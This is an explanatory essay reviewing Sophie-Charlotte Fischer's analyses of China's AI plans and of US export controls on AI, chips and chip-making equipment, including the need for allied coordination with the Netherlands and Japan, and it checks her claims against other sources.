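# Sophie-Charlotte Fischer on artificial intelligence, export controls and international security

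## Who is Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, and what did she conclude about China's AI plans?

Sophie-Charlotte Fischer is a political scientist who writes about technology and international security, particularly artificial intelligence (AI) and the US-China rivalry over it. She has published mainly through the Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university of science and technology, and has been a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Her work covers China's plans for AI, governments' efforts to keep advanced technology from their rivals, and how a small neutral country like Switzerland should respond to both.

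An export control is a rule that bans the transfer of goods, software or knowledge abroad, or requires a license for it, for security or foreign-policy reasons. Many export controls cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A chip that trains a translation program can also train software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, so a seller can't tell from the product what the buyer will do with it. Great-power competition is rivalry between the strongest states, here the United States and China, for military, economic and technological advantage. AI fits awkwardly into this rivalry because private companies develop most of it, largely for civilian customers.

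### Career

Fischer has a BA in liberal arts and sciences from University College Maastricht and an MA in international security studies from Sciences Po Paris, according to a biography from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation. She worked for the Asia-Pacific office of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the NATO Defense College, the German Federal Foreign Office and the German Institute for Human Rights before joining the Center for Security Studies (CSS) as a doctoral student. The CSS researches Swiss and international security policy and publishes short briefings for general readers and a longer series, *CSS Studies*. GovAI studies how governments and companies should manage the effects of AI. It began inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent nonprofit in 2021.

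Fischer's thesis covered the role of private firms in developing new dual-use technologies, ways to regulate military AI, and the strategic development of AI in China and the United States, according to the author's note in her *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a CSS briefing of February 2018. That note is the last dated source on the doctorate, and it is unclear whether she finished it. The Stiftung Mercator biography describes her as still writing the thesis. It is undated but probably predates 2021, since it places GovAI at Oxford. Neither source gives a later post. *Sophie-Charlotte Fischer*, ETH Zurich's list of her publications, has 26 entries, including four from 2023: a chapter on American export controls, the volume that contains it (*Strategic Trends 2023*), a briefing on China's space programme, and a study of US-China interdependence with Michiel Foulon and Julian Kamasa. These are the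 latest works that can be dated with confidence.

The same list includes *The evolution of targeted killing practices*, a 2017 article Fischer wrote with Michael Haas for the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*. Targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a particular person who is not in its custody, and is best known from American drone strikes. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Haas and Fischer considered the two together in relation to future conflict and the international order. The article belongs with the part of her thesis on military AI.

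### The 2018 analysis

The CSS also published the February 2018 briefing in English, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Fischer argued that the United States still led in AI, but that China was close behind and catching up. China's growth since 1978 had depended on cheap labour and on copying foreign technology, and its government wanted an economy based on innovation. It had raised research spending until only the United States spent more, and a third of the world's "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) were already Chinese. Fischer therefore considered it settled that China could innovate, but not how innovative it would be in the technologies that mattered most.

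Fischer traces China's turn to AI to March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years before experts had expected a machine to do so. She describes the defeat as a wake-up call for China's leaders, who then made AI a national priority. There is decent support for this. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* (2018), a GovAI report from the month after hers, cites two professors who advised on China's AI plan and called the match a "Sputnik moment". But AlphaGo probably sped up a shift that had already begun, as Ding also lists a good deal of earlier activity. The "Internet Plus" programme, closely tied to AI, dates from 2015. Ministries also issued a robotics plan in April 2016, only a month after the match, and it is hard to believe that they wrote it from scratch in that time.

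Fischer's analysis centres on the plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. She summarises its goals as catching up with the United States by 2020, overtaking it by 2025 and leading the world by 2030. (The English version has "the West" instead of the United States.) Readers can check her summary against DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four China specialists.

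| Year | Fischer's summary | The State Council's goal | Target size of core AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Catch up with the US | Technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Overtake the US | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; China the "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan |

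The first and last rows match well enough, but the middle one doesn't. The State Council did not promise to overtake any country by 2025, and its three goals do not mention the United States. A second summary, China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), likewise reduces the 2025 goal to a breakthrough in basic theory. China missed its 2025 target as Fischer describes it, but the target in the State Council's own wording was very easy to meet, since the State Council had already claimed a world lead in voice and visual recognition in the same 2017 document.

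Her reading is easier to defend as an interpretation than as a description of the plan's text, which doesn't contain it. Ding found that Chinese planners used American strategy in particular as a reference point, and thought it reasonable to suppose that they saw AI partly as a contest between two countries.

Fischer found the document full of ambitious targets but vague about how to reach them. The means she could identify were research money, AI lessons from primary school onwards, and foreign resources, which Chinese firms would obtain through acquisitions, venture capital and laboratories abroad. She concluded that the document's main purpose was to signal that the top of the Communist Party now cared about AI. Triolo and Webster, in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, caution that with any Chinese plan, one should ask whose interests and ambitions are behind it.

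The plan also had a military side. Fischer expected the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to want AI for combining and analysing data, supporting commanders' decisions and making weapons more autonomous. Her German and English versions differ on how far this might go. In German she wrote that the technology and China's resources offered a chance to gain a military lead over the United States, but in English she made the much more cautious claim that China could stop the United States from gaining an uncontested edge.

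### From plan to action

Fischer thought China was serious about the plan. The first evidence she cited was an action plan for 2018 to 2020, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued in December 2017. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows how specific it was. The ministry set four tasks: to develop smart products in eight categories, from networked cars to translation systems; to build up the sensors, chips and open-source software these products need; to bring AI into factories; and to provide shared support such as training data, testing and network security. Many of the targets were numerical. By 2020, face recognition in complex, moving scenes was to identify people correctly more than 90% of the time, and translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85% accuracy. A new data-centre chip was to perform 128 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision,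 a number format common in machine learning.

Her other evidence is weaker. She cited the "national AI team" of four companies that the government named in November 2017. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) reports that Alibaba was assigned smart cities, Tencent medical imaging, Baidu autonomous vehicles and iFlytek voice recognition. All four were already working in these areas, and New America's analysts suspected officials of wanting the credit. Fischer also pointed to a "gigantic" AI campus in Beijing with room for 400 companies. The analysts doubted that it would change much, because it seemed to have little money behind it and AI firms preferred districts that already had other AI firms. They also noted that earlier state campaigns for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013 had achieved little.

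Fischer and New America differ on how much the state added to China's AI development. They agree on the order of events, since Fischer wrote that the plan was meant to speed up an industrial development already under way. A 2017 call from the Ministry of Science and Technology for 13 "transformative" technology projects is better evidence for her side. One project was an AI chip that had to outperform a product of the American chipmaker Nvidia by 2021. Officials there were trying to fix a problem that the companies had not solved by themselves.

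### Strengths and weaknesses

Fischer thought that China had several advantages that suited AI especially well. She gave most weight to the close ties between the government and the leading companies, and to military-civil fusion, China's strategy of joining civilian and military research and industry. The armed forces, private companies and universities are meant to pool their work, so that one investment in a dual-use technology serves both economic growth and military modernisation. American companies, by contrast, follow the market, and the Pentagon has to win them over. New America's account supports her view to some extent, since three PLA organisations were part of the office that coordinated the 2017 plan. Ding was more sceptical. He called it a myth that China's approach was top-down and monolithic, because ministries, local governments, companies and laboratories were all pursuing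 their own interests.

Another advantage was the openness of AI research. Unlike nuclear engineers, AI researchers publish an unusual amount of their work openly, so Chinese laboratories, like those elsewhere, could build on the results of companies and universities anywhere. China also had more internet and smartphone users than any other country and weak privacy protection, which gave its companies enormous datasets for training. Light regulation and fewer ethical scruples let them introduce new applications quickly, and Fischer compared Chinese society to a giant test laboratory. She noted that police cameras with face recognition might help solve crimes but also tightened control over the population. She cited the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who coined the term "digital Leninism" for the government's use of AI and big data and warned that the model might spread.

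Ding had doubts about the data argument. He wrote that a new Chinese data protection law might end the easy access to personal data, and that China's closed internet, which reserved users' data for domestic firms, also cut those firms off from data pooled across borders.

Fischer identified chips and talent as China's weaknesses. China had not managed to develop the high-performance chips that training requires, and it had too few experienced AI specialists, so Chinese companies were recruiting aggressively at home and abroad. In its plan, the State Council had admitted both gaps, but its list was longer and began with basic theory and core algorithms. Fischer says little about theory or algorithms beyond a remark in the English version that Chinese papers outnumbered American ones but had less impact as measured by citations. New America's analysts judged China significantly behind in both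 academic theory and semiconductors.

The last part of the briefing is quite harsh on Washington. Fischer argued that the United States was mostly reacting, trying to block Chinese investment in American AI firms when it could have been extending its own lead. The Trump administration had shelved the AI research strategy that the Obama administration published in 2016. The White House science office had lost most of its staff (down to a quarter in the German version, a third in the English). Restrictive immigration policy made it harder to hire specialists, and the Pentagon struggled to attract them because of its slow procurement and aversion to risk. She concluded that, in the long run, China might benefit from the lack of an American strategy as well as from its own efforts.

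### Ding's index

"Closely followed" is vague, and Ding tried to measure the gap. He split AI development into four drivers (hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector), looked for measures of each country's share of the world total, and averaged the four with equal weights. A country with the whole world total for every driver would score 100. The United States scored 33 and China 17.

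China trailed the United States on every driver except data. In 2015 it had 4% of world semiconductor production, compared with 50% for the United States. It had about 39,000 AI researchers to America's 78,000, and only a quarter of them had more than ten years' experience, compared with nearly half of the Americans. It had 23% of the world's AI companies, while the United States had 42%. Ding found that data would need more than four times the weight of each of the other drivers for China's lead in data to make up for its deficits elsewhere.

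These figures are rough, and Ding presents them as a first attempt. He counted mobile phone users as a stand-in for data because he could not find comparable figures for the data itself. One source put investment in Chinese AI firms at $2.6 billion and another at $9.6 billion, although they may cover different periods. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups also rose from about 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The gap could therefore have been closing, as Fischer claimed, even if China was at half the American level when Ding made his estimate.

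Ding thanks Fischer for comments on his report, and the two agree about chips, talent and data. They differ in tone and precision, and Ding's version is more useful. Fischer's briefing might leave a reader thinking that the race was nearly level, but Ding makes clear that it wasn't and that chips were a large part of the reason. He adds that catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all".

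### The forecast in 2026

Fischer's warning not to underestimate China has held up well. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. They are some months behind the strongest American systems, a much smaller gap than Ding's two-to-one ratio might have suggested.

It is less clear that the 2017 plan deserves the credit. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that did most to change foreign opinion, was not on the national team. Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in February 2025, argued that observers might have predicted its success from signs such as government recognition and closeness to leading national research institutions. He noted that DeepSeek was one of thirty main drafters of a data security standard in 2023, and that an affiliate held official "high-tech enterprise" status. This shows that officials had noticed the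 company, but it is weak evidence that they made it succeed. Alibaba, which was on the team, has also become a major publisher of open-weight models, but its assignment in 2017 was smart cities.

Of the two weaknesses, the one in talent has faded. MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, credits the country with a fast-growing talent base and high-impact research in its overview *Artificial Intelligence*. The weakness in chips remains, despite some progress. In August 2025, MERICS notes, DeepSeek announced that its V3.1 model would support a number format better suited to Chinese-made chips. Huawei's Ascend chips can already run DeepSeek models. But running a finished model is generally less demanding than training a new one, and Fischer was referring to training when she called high-end chips necessary.

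China also cannot simply buy what it lacks. According to MERICS, American export controls have since October 2022 restricted its access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Ding reported in 2018, before these controls, that domestic production of integrated circuits met less than 13% of the country's demand.

Of the strengths, open publication seems to have mattered most. Chinese laboratories built on methods that others had published, and now publish influential models of their own. The data advantage is less evident in the results. Language models learn largely from text and code, much of it available to developers everywhere, and camera footage or payment records from Chinese cities are of limited help in training them. If anything, computing power deserved the extra weight that Ding tested for data. Some of the foreign links that Fischer counted on have also weakened.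 She thought it remarkable that Google was opening an AI centre in Beijing, but MERICS reports that American technology giants have since cut back or stopped their AI research in China.

Her criticism of Washington has held up less well. The first Trump administration issued an executive order on AI in February 2019, a year after her briefing, and the American lead survived that year without obvious damage. She had credited the lead to companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, and companies have maintained it with or without a federal strategy.

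Fischer listed military-civil fusion as one of China's advantages, but she did not predict that it would help to make China's worst weakness harder to repair. China's hope of using AI to modernise its armed forces was one of the reasons for the American controls on chip exports. In 2018 she had expected AI to be very difficult to control, because specialists and capital move freely, researchers publish their results, and software is intangible. All of that was true, but advanced chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and very few companies can make them.

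## When can export controls on AI work?

In her 2018 briefing, Fischer mentioned only briefly that AI would be hard to control. Eighteen months later she developed the argument in full with two colleagues at GovAI, Jade Leung and the centre's director, Allan Dafoe. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) argued that export controls are at best a niche tool for preserving America's lead, because most of what goes into AI doesn't meet the conditions under which controls work.

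In November 2018, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of dual-use goods, published a notice asking the public which "emerging technologies" were important enough to national security to need new controls. The AI entry, the longest of the notice's 14 categories, covered nearly the whole field, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, game playing and AI chips. BIS received 245 comments. According to *AI Policy Levers*, a GovAI report by Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), many researchers and companies objected that controls would obstruct the exchange of ideas, make recruitment harder and put American firms at a disadvantage.

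Leung and colleagues thought Washington was turning to export controls, a Cold War tool, even though Cold War conditions no longer applied. During the Cold War, the government funded strategic industries, firms in those industries depended on it, and American companies led the world in products such as radar and aero-engines. The leading AI companies don't depend on government money, and many of their employees don't see themselves as working to give one country an advantage.

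### Three tests

One of the article's three tests is whether the country or coalition imposing the control dominates supply. If it doesn't, buyers go elsewhere and the product becomes no scarcer. According to the article, there were few AI components that the United States clearly monopolized or that other producers were willing to join it in withholding.

Another factor is whether anyone can physically control the item. This is easiest with large, tangible goods that leave through a few ports. An algorithm fits on a thumb drive and can leave through any internet connection. Skills, such as a researcher's sense of where the next breakthrough might be, are even harder to control. A government can restrict them only by restricting people, and American law already does so to some extent. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technical data to a foreigner inside the United States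 counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The authors warned that more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States was foreign, with the largest group from China. Researchers shut out by the rules would take their skills to America's competitors.

The last test, whether the security gain outweighs the harm to firms, science and alliances, is the hardest to apply. Companies can count lost sales, but the gain is something that a rival did not manage to build. The article gives no way to measure that gain and doesn't specify how much of a market counts as dominance, so two people could apply the tests honestly and still disagree.

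The authors made one exception, for the equipment and expertise needed to design and produce AI processors. A few democracies, including the United States, still had an edge there, so controls could plausibly work.

To take an example that isn't from the article, suppose a government is considering controls on a lithography machine, an AI chip and a file of model weights.

- **The lithography machine** uses light to print circuits on silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced kind, so a coalition that includes the Netherlands dominates supply, though the United States alone does not. The machine is enormous and needs the maker's engineers to install and maintain it. The main costs are ASML's lost sales and a stronger incentive for China to build its own. It passes the first two tests easily and probably the third.
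- **The AI chip** also has few suppliers. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues counted two firms selling advanced graphics processors and three running state-of-the-art chip factories. But a chip is small enough to smuggle, and a customer may not need to import it at all. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) identifies cloud computing as a loophole and warns that closing it could harm research at American universities. The chip passes on supply, passes only partly on control, and is debatable on cost.
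- **Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it processes information. If the developer has published them, a control is pointless. If they belong to an unreleased model that is better than any other, one company has the whole supply. Keeping them in is then a matter of computer security, since a thief won't apply for an export license. The cost is small for a company that sells access and never the file, but high for one that publishes its models.

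### The satellite evidence

The article's main evidence on cost comes from satellites. The Strom Thurmond Act moved communications satellites and their components onto the US Munitions List, the list of goods that the State Department licenses as arms. Leung and colleagues write that this helped reduce the American share of the satellite-component market from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999.

The figure doesn't support the claim, because the dates don't fit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, the transfer took effect on 15 March 1999, so the law was in force for less than ten months of a five-year period. For much of the rest, the rules were looser than before, as Hoffner (2020) explains in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (ITAR is the set of rules for arms exports). The Commerce Department had taken over satellite licensing in 1996. Some buyers may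 have reacted early, after Congress passed the law in 1998, but that can't explain the preceding years.

Lamb (2005), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, lists other causes: new foreign competitors with lighter export rules, unfavourable exchange rates and European governments that were promoting their own space industries. He still concludes that the controls made things worse and did more harm than good. Part of the harm was to security itself, because American military satellite programmes came to rely more on foreign suppliers.

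Better evidence for the article's claim dates from after March 1999. The trade magazine Via Satellite (2000) reported that American firms had won 75% of satellite contracts from 1995 to 1999, but only 38% in early 2000. It added that it might be impossible to tell how much of the decline the controls caused. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) cites an earlier government study in which the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. That study estimated lost foreign sales at $588 million a year between 2003 and 2006.

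Hoffner has several objections to the revenue figures. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order, so many of the satellites behind the high 1996–98 figure were sold in the early 1990s, when the State Department's strict rules also applied. The dot-com crash then bankrupted some large American satellite operators. The biggest problem for critics of controls is that the American share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The lost sales, which the companies estimated themselves, were about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only 1% of its total revenue.

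The objection about launch dates doesn't apply to the contract figures, though a few months of orders is a small sample. American manufacturers probably did lose business because of the controls, particularly around 2000, but the damage was smaller and less lasting than the article implies. The case may be better evidence for the supply test, since buyers could also get satellites from European firms.

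### The cryptography evidence

Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI software, and the article's argument is stronger here. According to the article, controls failed to stop encryption products from spreading and cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Fischer and colleagues give the history in an appendix to their 2021 report.

The American government had a near-monopoly on cryptography until the 1970s. In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to contain the research that followed, with little success. When it demanded that Xerox withhold a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's scientists, Xerox complied, but a reviewer leaked the paper online and the NSA gave up.

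Controls on products lasted longer. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually only weak versions abroad. Many made a single weak version for both markets, so the controls also left Americans less well protected. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued, arguing that the rules violated his freedom of speech, and won in two federal courts. The Clinton administration relaxed the controls substantially in 1998 and 2000. A rule against publishing AI code might well face a lawsuit like Bernstein's.

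But the controls were of some use to the people who wanted them, because for years much of the encryption that America exported was weak. An intelligence agency might consider that worth the drawbacks. The article's test for these controls is whether they prevented the technology from spreading. But it describes the aim of Cold War controls as "denying or delaying" Soviet acquisition, and delay is a much easier standard to meet.

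### What the authors wanted instead

Leung and colleagues proposed that the United States concentrate on strengthening its own position. They said it should improve science and mathematics education and make it easier for foreign researchers to come and stay. A skilled worker's visa took several months in the United States, compared with two weeks in Canada. They also said the country should work closely with allies and offer the world a persuasive vision for AI that took the social and economic risks seriously. They added that cooperation with China on AI safety research and technical standards might be necessary even to preserve American leadership.

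The immigration proposal follows most directly from the rest of the article. If skills are valuable and a government can't stop them from spreading, it makes sense to attract the people who have them. The global vision is much vaguer. This agenda probably couldn't replace export controls for a government that wants to slow a rival down, since better schools take many years to produce researchers and don't stop a Chinese laboratory from buying chips next month.

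### The ten levers

*AI Policy Levers*, which GovAI published in March 2021 with Fischer as first of eight authors, covers what the US government could do under existing law and how likely it was to do it. Unlike the 2019 article, which was about what the government should do, the report makes no recommendations.

Fischer and her co-authors began with a list of tools from their earlier research and asked experts for additions. They then studied each tool's legal basis, past uses and likely costs. They considered only formal measures that act directly on people and organisations in the United States. Their ranking is subjective and based largely on how easily the government could justify each tool on national security grounds.

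| Rank | Lever | Likelihood of use for AI, as judged in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal research funding | In use; more likely |
| 2 | Limits on foreign investment | In use; more likely |
| 3 | Export controls | In use; more likely |
| 4 | Stricter visa vetting | In limited use; more plausible |
| 5 | Easier visas for talent | Major reform unlikely |
| 6 | Secrecy orders on patent applications | Perhaps in isolated use; wide use highly unlikely outside a crisis |
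| 7 | Voluntary screening of papers before publication | Unlikely unless security fears rise sharply |
| 8 | Defense Production Act | Unlikely unless security fears rise sharply |
| 9 | Antitrust enforcement | Unlikely for security purposes |
| 10 | "Born secret" doctrine | Very unlikely unless security fears rise sharply |

Fischer and colleagues found that the sweeping 2018 notice had led to only one new rule aimed at AI, a January 2020 control on software for analysing geospatial imagery. Controls on chips and chip-making equipment were already extensive but, oddly, were strictest for field-programmable gate arrays, which buyers can reconfigure after manufacture, and minimal for graphics processors, which train most large AI models. Fischer and colleagues expected more controls but warned that they could weaken American industry and provoke retaliation.

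They reason similarly about visa vetting. Vetting might prevent some espionage, especially the loss of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. But most large-scale theft happens through hacking or corporate investments and acquisitions, and slow, unpredictable visa decisions drive away talent that American firms need.

The "born secret" doctrine comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which classifies information about making nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher produces it. The report put it last because the government had funded nuclear research and already kept it secret, whereas AI research is mostly private and open. The existing Act may offer a narrower route that the report didn't consider. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, examines how the Act might apply to AI systems that can disclose nuclear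 secrets.

### What Washington did next

The top of the ranking has held up, but it was a fairly safe forecast because the government was already using all three levers. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research. The chip controls of October 2022 covered the graphics processors that earlier rules had largely left uncontrolled. These controls were close to the exception in the 2019 article and far from the list of algorithms in the 2018 notice.

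Fischer and colleagues' clearest misjudgement concerned the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. They found it difficult to imagine why or how the government would apply it to AI, except perhaps to obtain specialised chips. In October 2023 President Biden used it to get information instead, ordering developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

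Washington also made one serious attempt to control model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports worldwide and, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes, extended controls to weights. The weight controls covered only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and unpublished weights are the only kind that it makes some sense to control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule, days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so the rule was never tested.

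The administration then moved in the opposite direction. Phenomenal World (2025) describes its new priority as exporting the American AI "stack", including foundation models, around the world. Some members of Congress prefer more control. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a bipartisan bill that would give BIS authority over exports of certain AI systems.

### Are chips still a choke point?

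The case for export controls now rests mainly on the claim that advanced chips are a choke point, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Developers need these chips to train models and to run them for customers. On this view, a control can work even if some chips get through. If it makes chips more expensive and harder to get in large numbers, a rival can train fewer models and serve fewer users. IAPS's *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips* therefore recommends closing gaps in the controls by banning remote access to controlled chips, preventing smuggling and limiting licenses for Nvidia's H200.

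Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that this focus on hardware is outdated. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets. Developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and designs as well as more computing power, and DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model despite the controls. Competition also depends on how quickly a society puts AI to use, and small models on modest chips may be enough for that. Washington has also been inconsistent, easing controls on the H200 chip while Congress works on a bill that would make companies verify where their chips are.

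The point about smuggling is strong, but it could equally support better enforcement. DeepSeek is a weaker example than it looks. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), the company trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. It also reportedly trained an earlier model on chips stockpiled before the 2022 controls. Its success shows what good engineers can do with chips that the rules allowed. Better algorithms also help American companies, which can run the same improvements on more hardware. And using AI across a whole economy takes a great deal of computing power, even if each model is small.

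Chatham House concedes that controls seem to limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. It mainly argues against the belief that chips are a permanent choke point, and is probably right. But two of the three additional layers it recommends, thresholds on training compute and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, also depend on controlling hardware. It says little about chip-making equipment, which Leung and colleagues identified as the exception in 2019. More efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips a laboratory needs, but they don't help a factory make chips.

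## Why does the United States need its allies, and what follows for Europe and Switzerland?

In 2019, Fischer and her co-authors thought export controls could plausibly work only for chip-making equipment. But the United States makes only part of that equipment, and much of the rest comes from allies that sell a lot of it to China. In *Silicon Curtain*, her chapter on American export controls, Fischer (2023) argued that these controls are unlikely to work in the long run unless those allies adopt similar ones. Otherwise China keeps some of its suppliers, while American companies lose sales and the research money those sales bring in.

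### The Cold War precedent

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Eastern bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Fischer gives several reasons why conditions were fairly good for enforcing its rules. By one estimate, about 70% of the world's most advanced technology in the 1970s came from American companies and government agencies. (She takes the figure from a 1985 article, and such a share would be hard to measure exactly.) Production was also much less international than it is now. The allies had needed American economic and military aid after the Second World War, and they broadly agreed with Washington about who the enemy was.

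The Soviet Union still obtained Western computers, semiconductors, lasers and optics in the 1970s and 1980s, despite CoCom. Companies resented the rules, and West Germany and Britain wanted more trade with the East, arguing that it would give them political influence there. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons, opens with the case of Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which sold the Soviets milling machinery for advanced submarine propellers although both companies came from CoCom countries. American analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarines had the new propellers, which made the submarines much harder to track.

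The allies also disagreed about China. In 1952 they set up a separate committee, CHINCOM, to apply stricter controls to China than to the Soviet bloc. It lasted five years, because Britain, France and the United States could not agree on how strict to be.

It is unclear how much CoCom achieved. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA revealed that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits because enforcement was weak. The study attributes most of the Soviet lag to the Soviet economy, which couldn't absorb or spread the technology it got. If that is right, a new CoCom would achieve less against China, whose companies are good at absorbing and spreading technology.

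### Why existing bodies can't do the job

CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, but its founders designed it for a different problem, keeping weapons from "states of concern". The Clinton administration also hoped to bring Russia and China into an American-led order, so Russia became a member.

Fischer explains that the Wassenaar Arrangement is nearly useless against China. Its members decide by consensus, so Russia can obstruct any control that would hurt China, its partner. Membership is voluntary, nobody enforces the common control list, and Taiwan and Singapore don't belong. The other export control regimes cover only nuclear, chemical, biological or missile technology.

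Newer forums hadn't filled the gap by 2023. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council was very useful for coordinating controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but EU states were reluctant to use it openly against China. The "Chip 4" group of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan started badly because its members feared Chinese retaliation. The export control experts Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf had proposed a "CoCom 2.0" of technologically advanced democracies, and the US Senate had suggested something similar, but neither proposal had produced results.

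### From slowing China to freezing its progress

American worries about Chinese technology predate Donald Trump, but his first administration was the first to act broadly against China's technology sector. One of its main tools was the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that need a license to receive some or all controlled American goods. Another was the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Under this rule, a chip factory in Taiwan that uses controlled American machines or software can't supply the Chinese company Huawei without Washington's permission. The administration also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. Fischer concedes that this approach achieved some of its goals but thinks it severely strained relations with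 allies.

She argues that President Biden then changed the goal itself. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was no longer enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead" and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Fischer takes this to mean that Washington wanted to freeze China's progress in the most important technologies. Sullivan did not go quite that far, but the controls that followed in October 2022 support her interpretation. Besides chips and chip-making equipment, they covered the know-how and parts China would need to build such equipment itself. They also set fixed performance limits, so the technology China was allowed to buy would fall further behind as other countries advanced.

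Biden imposed these controls before any ally had agreed to join, which Fischer considers a great risk. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned American equipment makers that it could take nine months to bring the allies in.

### The machines

A chip goes through three main steps: design, fabrication, and assembly and testing. American companies supply most of the design software, Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and China has the largest share of assembly and testing. Fabrication takes more than 50 types of equipment, and only a few companies make the most advanced kinds. These companies include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands.

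American companies are strong in many of these types but not in advanced lithography, where Dutch and Japanese companies dominate. The most advanced machines, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the next best and are still very useful to a Chinese factory. Fischer also worried that Dutch and Japanese companies would start making the types of equipment that American companies dominate, and take over the Chinese customers the Americans had to give up.

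Washington could skip the negotiations and apply its own rules to any foreign machine that depends on American technology. Fischer objects that allied governments and companies might then deliberately cut their use of American parts, which would weaken the same threat next time. This is plausible, but it would happen slowly, since redesigning a lithography machine takes years. Her claim that Washington needs its allies therefore concerns the long run, and she doesn't estimate how long that is. In the short run coercion has worked rather well; ASML, for example, has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

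### The Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch and Japanese governments were slow to follow the October 2022 controls, and Fischer thinks this was mainly because they saw China differently. The United States regards China as its chief competitor and a threat. The Dutch, like the EU as a whole, see it as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival, and they worry far more about Russia. Japan is closer to the American view because of its territorial dispute with China over the Senkaku islands and the danger of a war over Taiwan, but China is also its largest trading partner.

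Japan also had commercial interests at stake. Tokyo Electron reportedly earned about a quarter of its revenue in China. According to reports that Fischer cites, the Japanese government wanted controls that would send Beijing a message but still let Japanese companies keep doing business there.

Both governments also disliked being pressured. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said that her country would not copy the American measures "one-to-one". But both countries depend on the United States for their defence, and the war in Ukraine had just reminded them of it. Fischer thinks this gave Washington considerable leverage, but says it was unclear whether American officials had used it.

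In January 2023 news came that the American, Dutch and Japanese governments had reached an agreement "in principle". Fischer called it a great success for Biden, but the governments had published almost nothing about it and avoided naming China as the target. They apparently still had to settle which machines it covered and whether Dutch and Japanese citizens could keep working for advanced chipmakers in China. She expected the Dutch rules, and perhaps the Japanese ones, to be milder than the American rules.

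Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules that September, about nine and eleven months after the American controls, so Raimondo's guess was close. Fischer was right about the Dutch rules, which covered only some DUV machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). American lawmakers are still trying to close the gap.

### Looser for Nvidia, tighter for ASML

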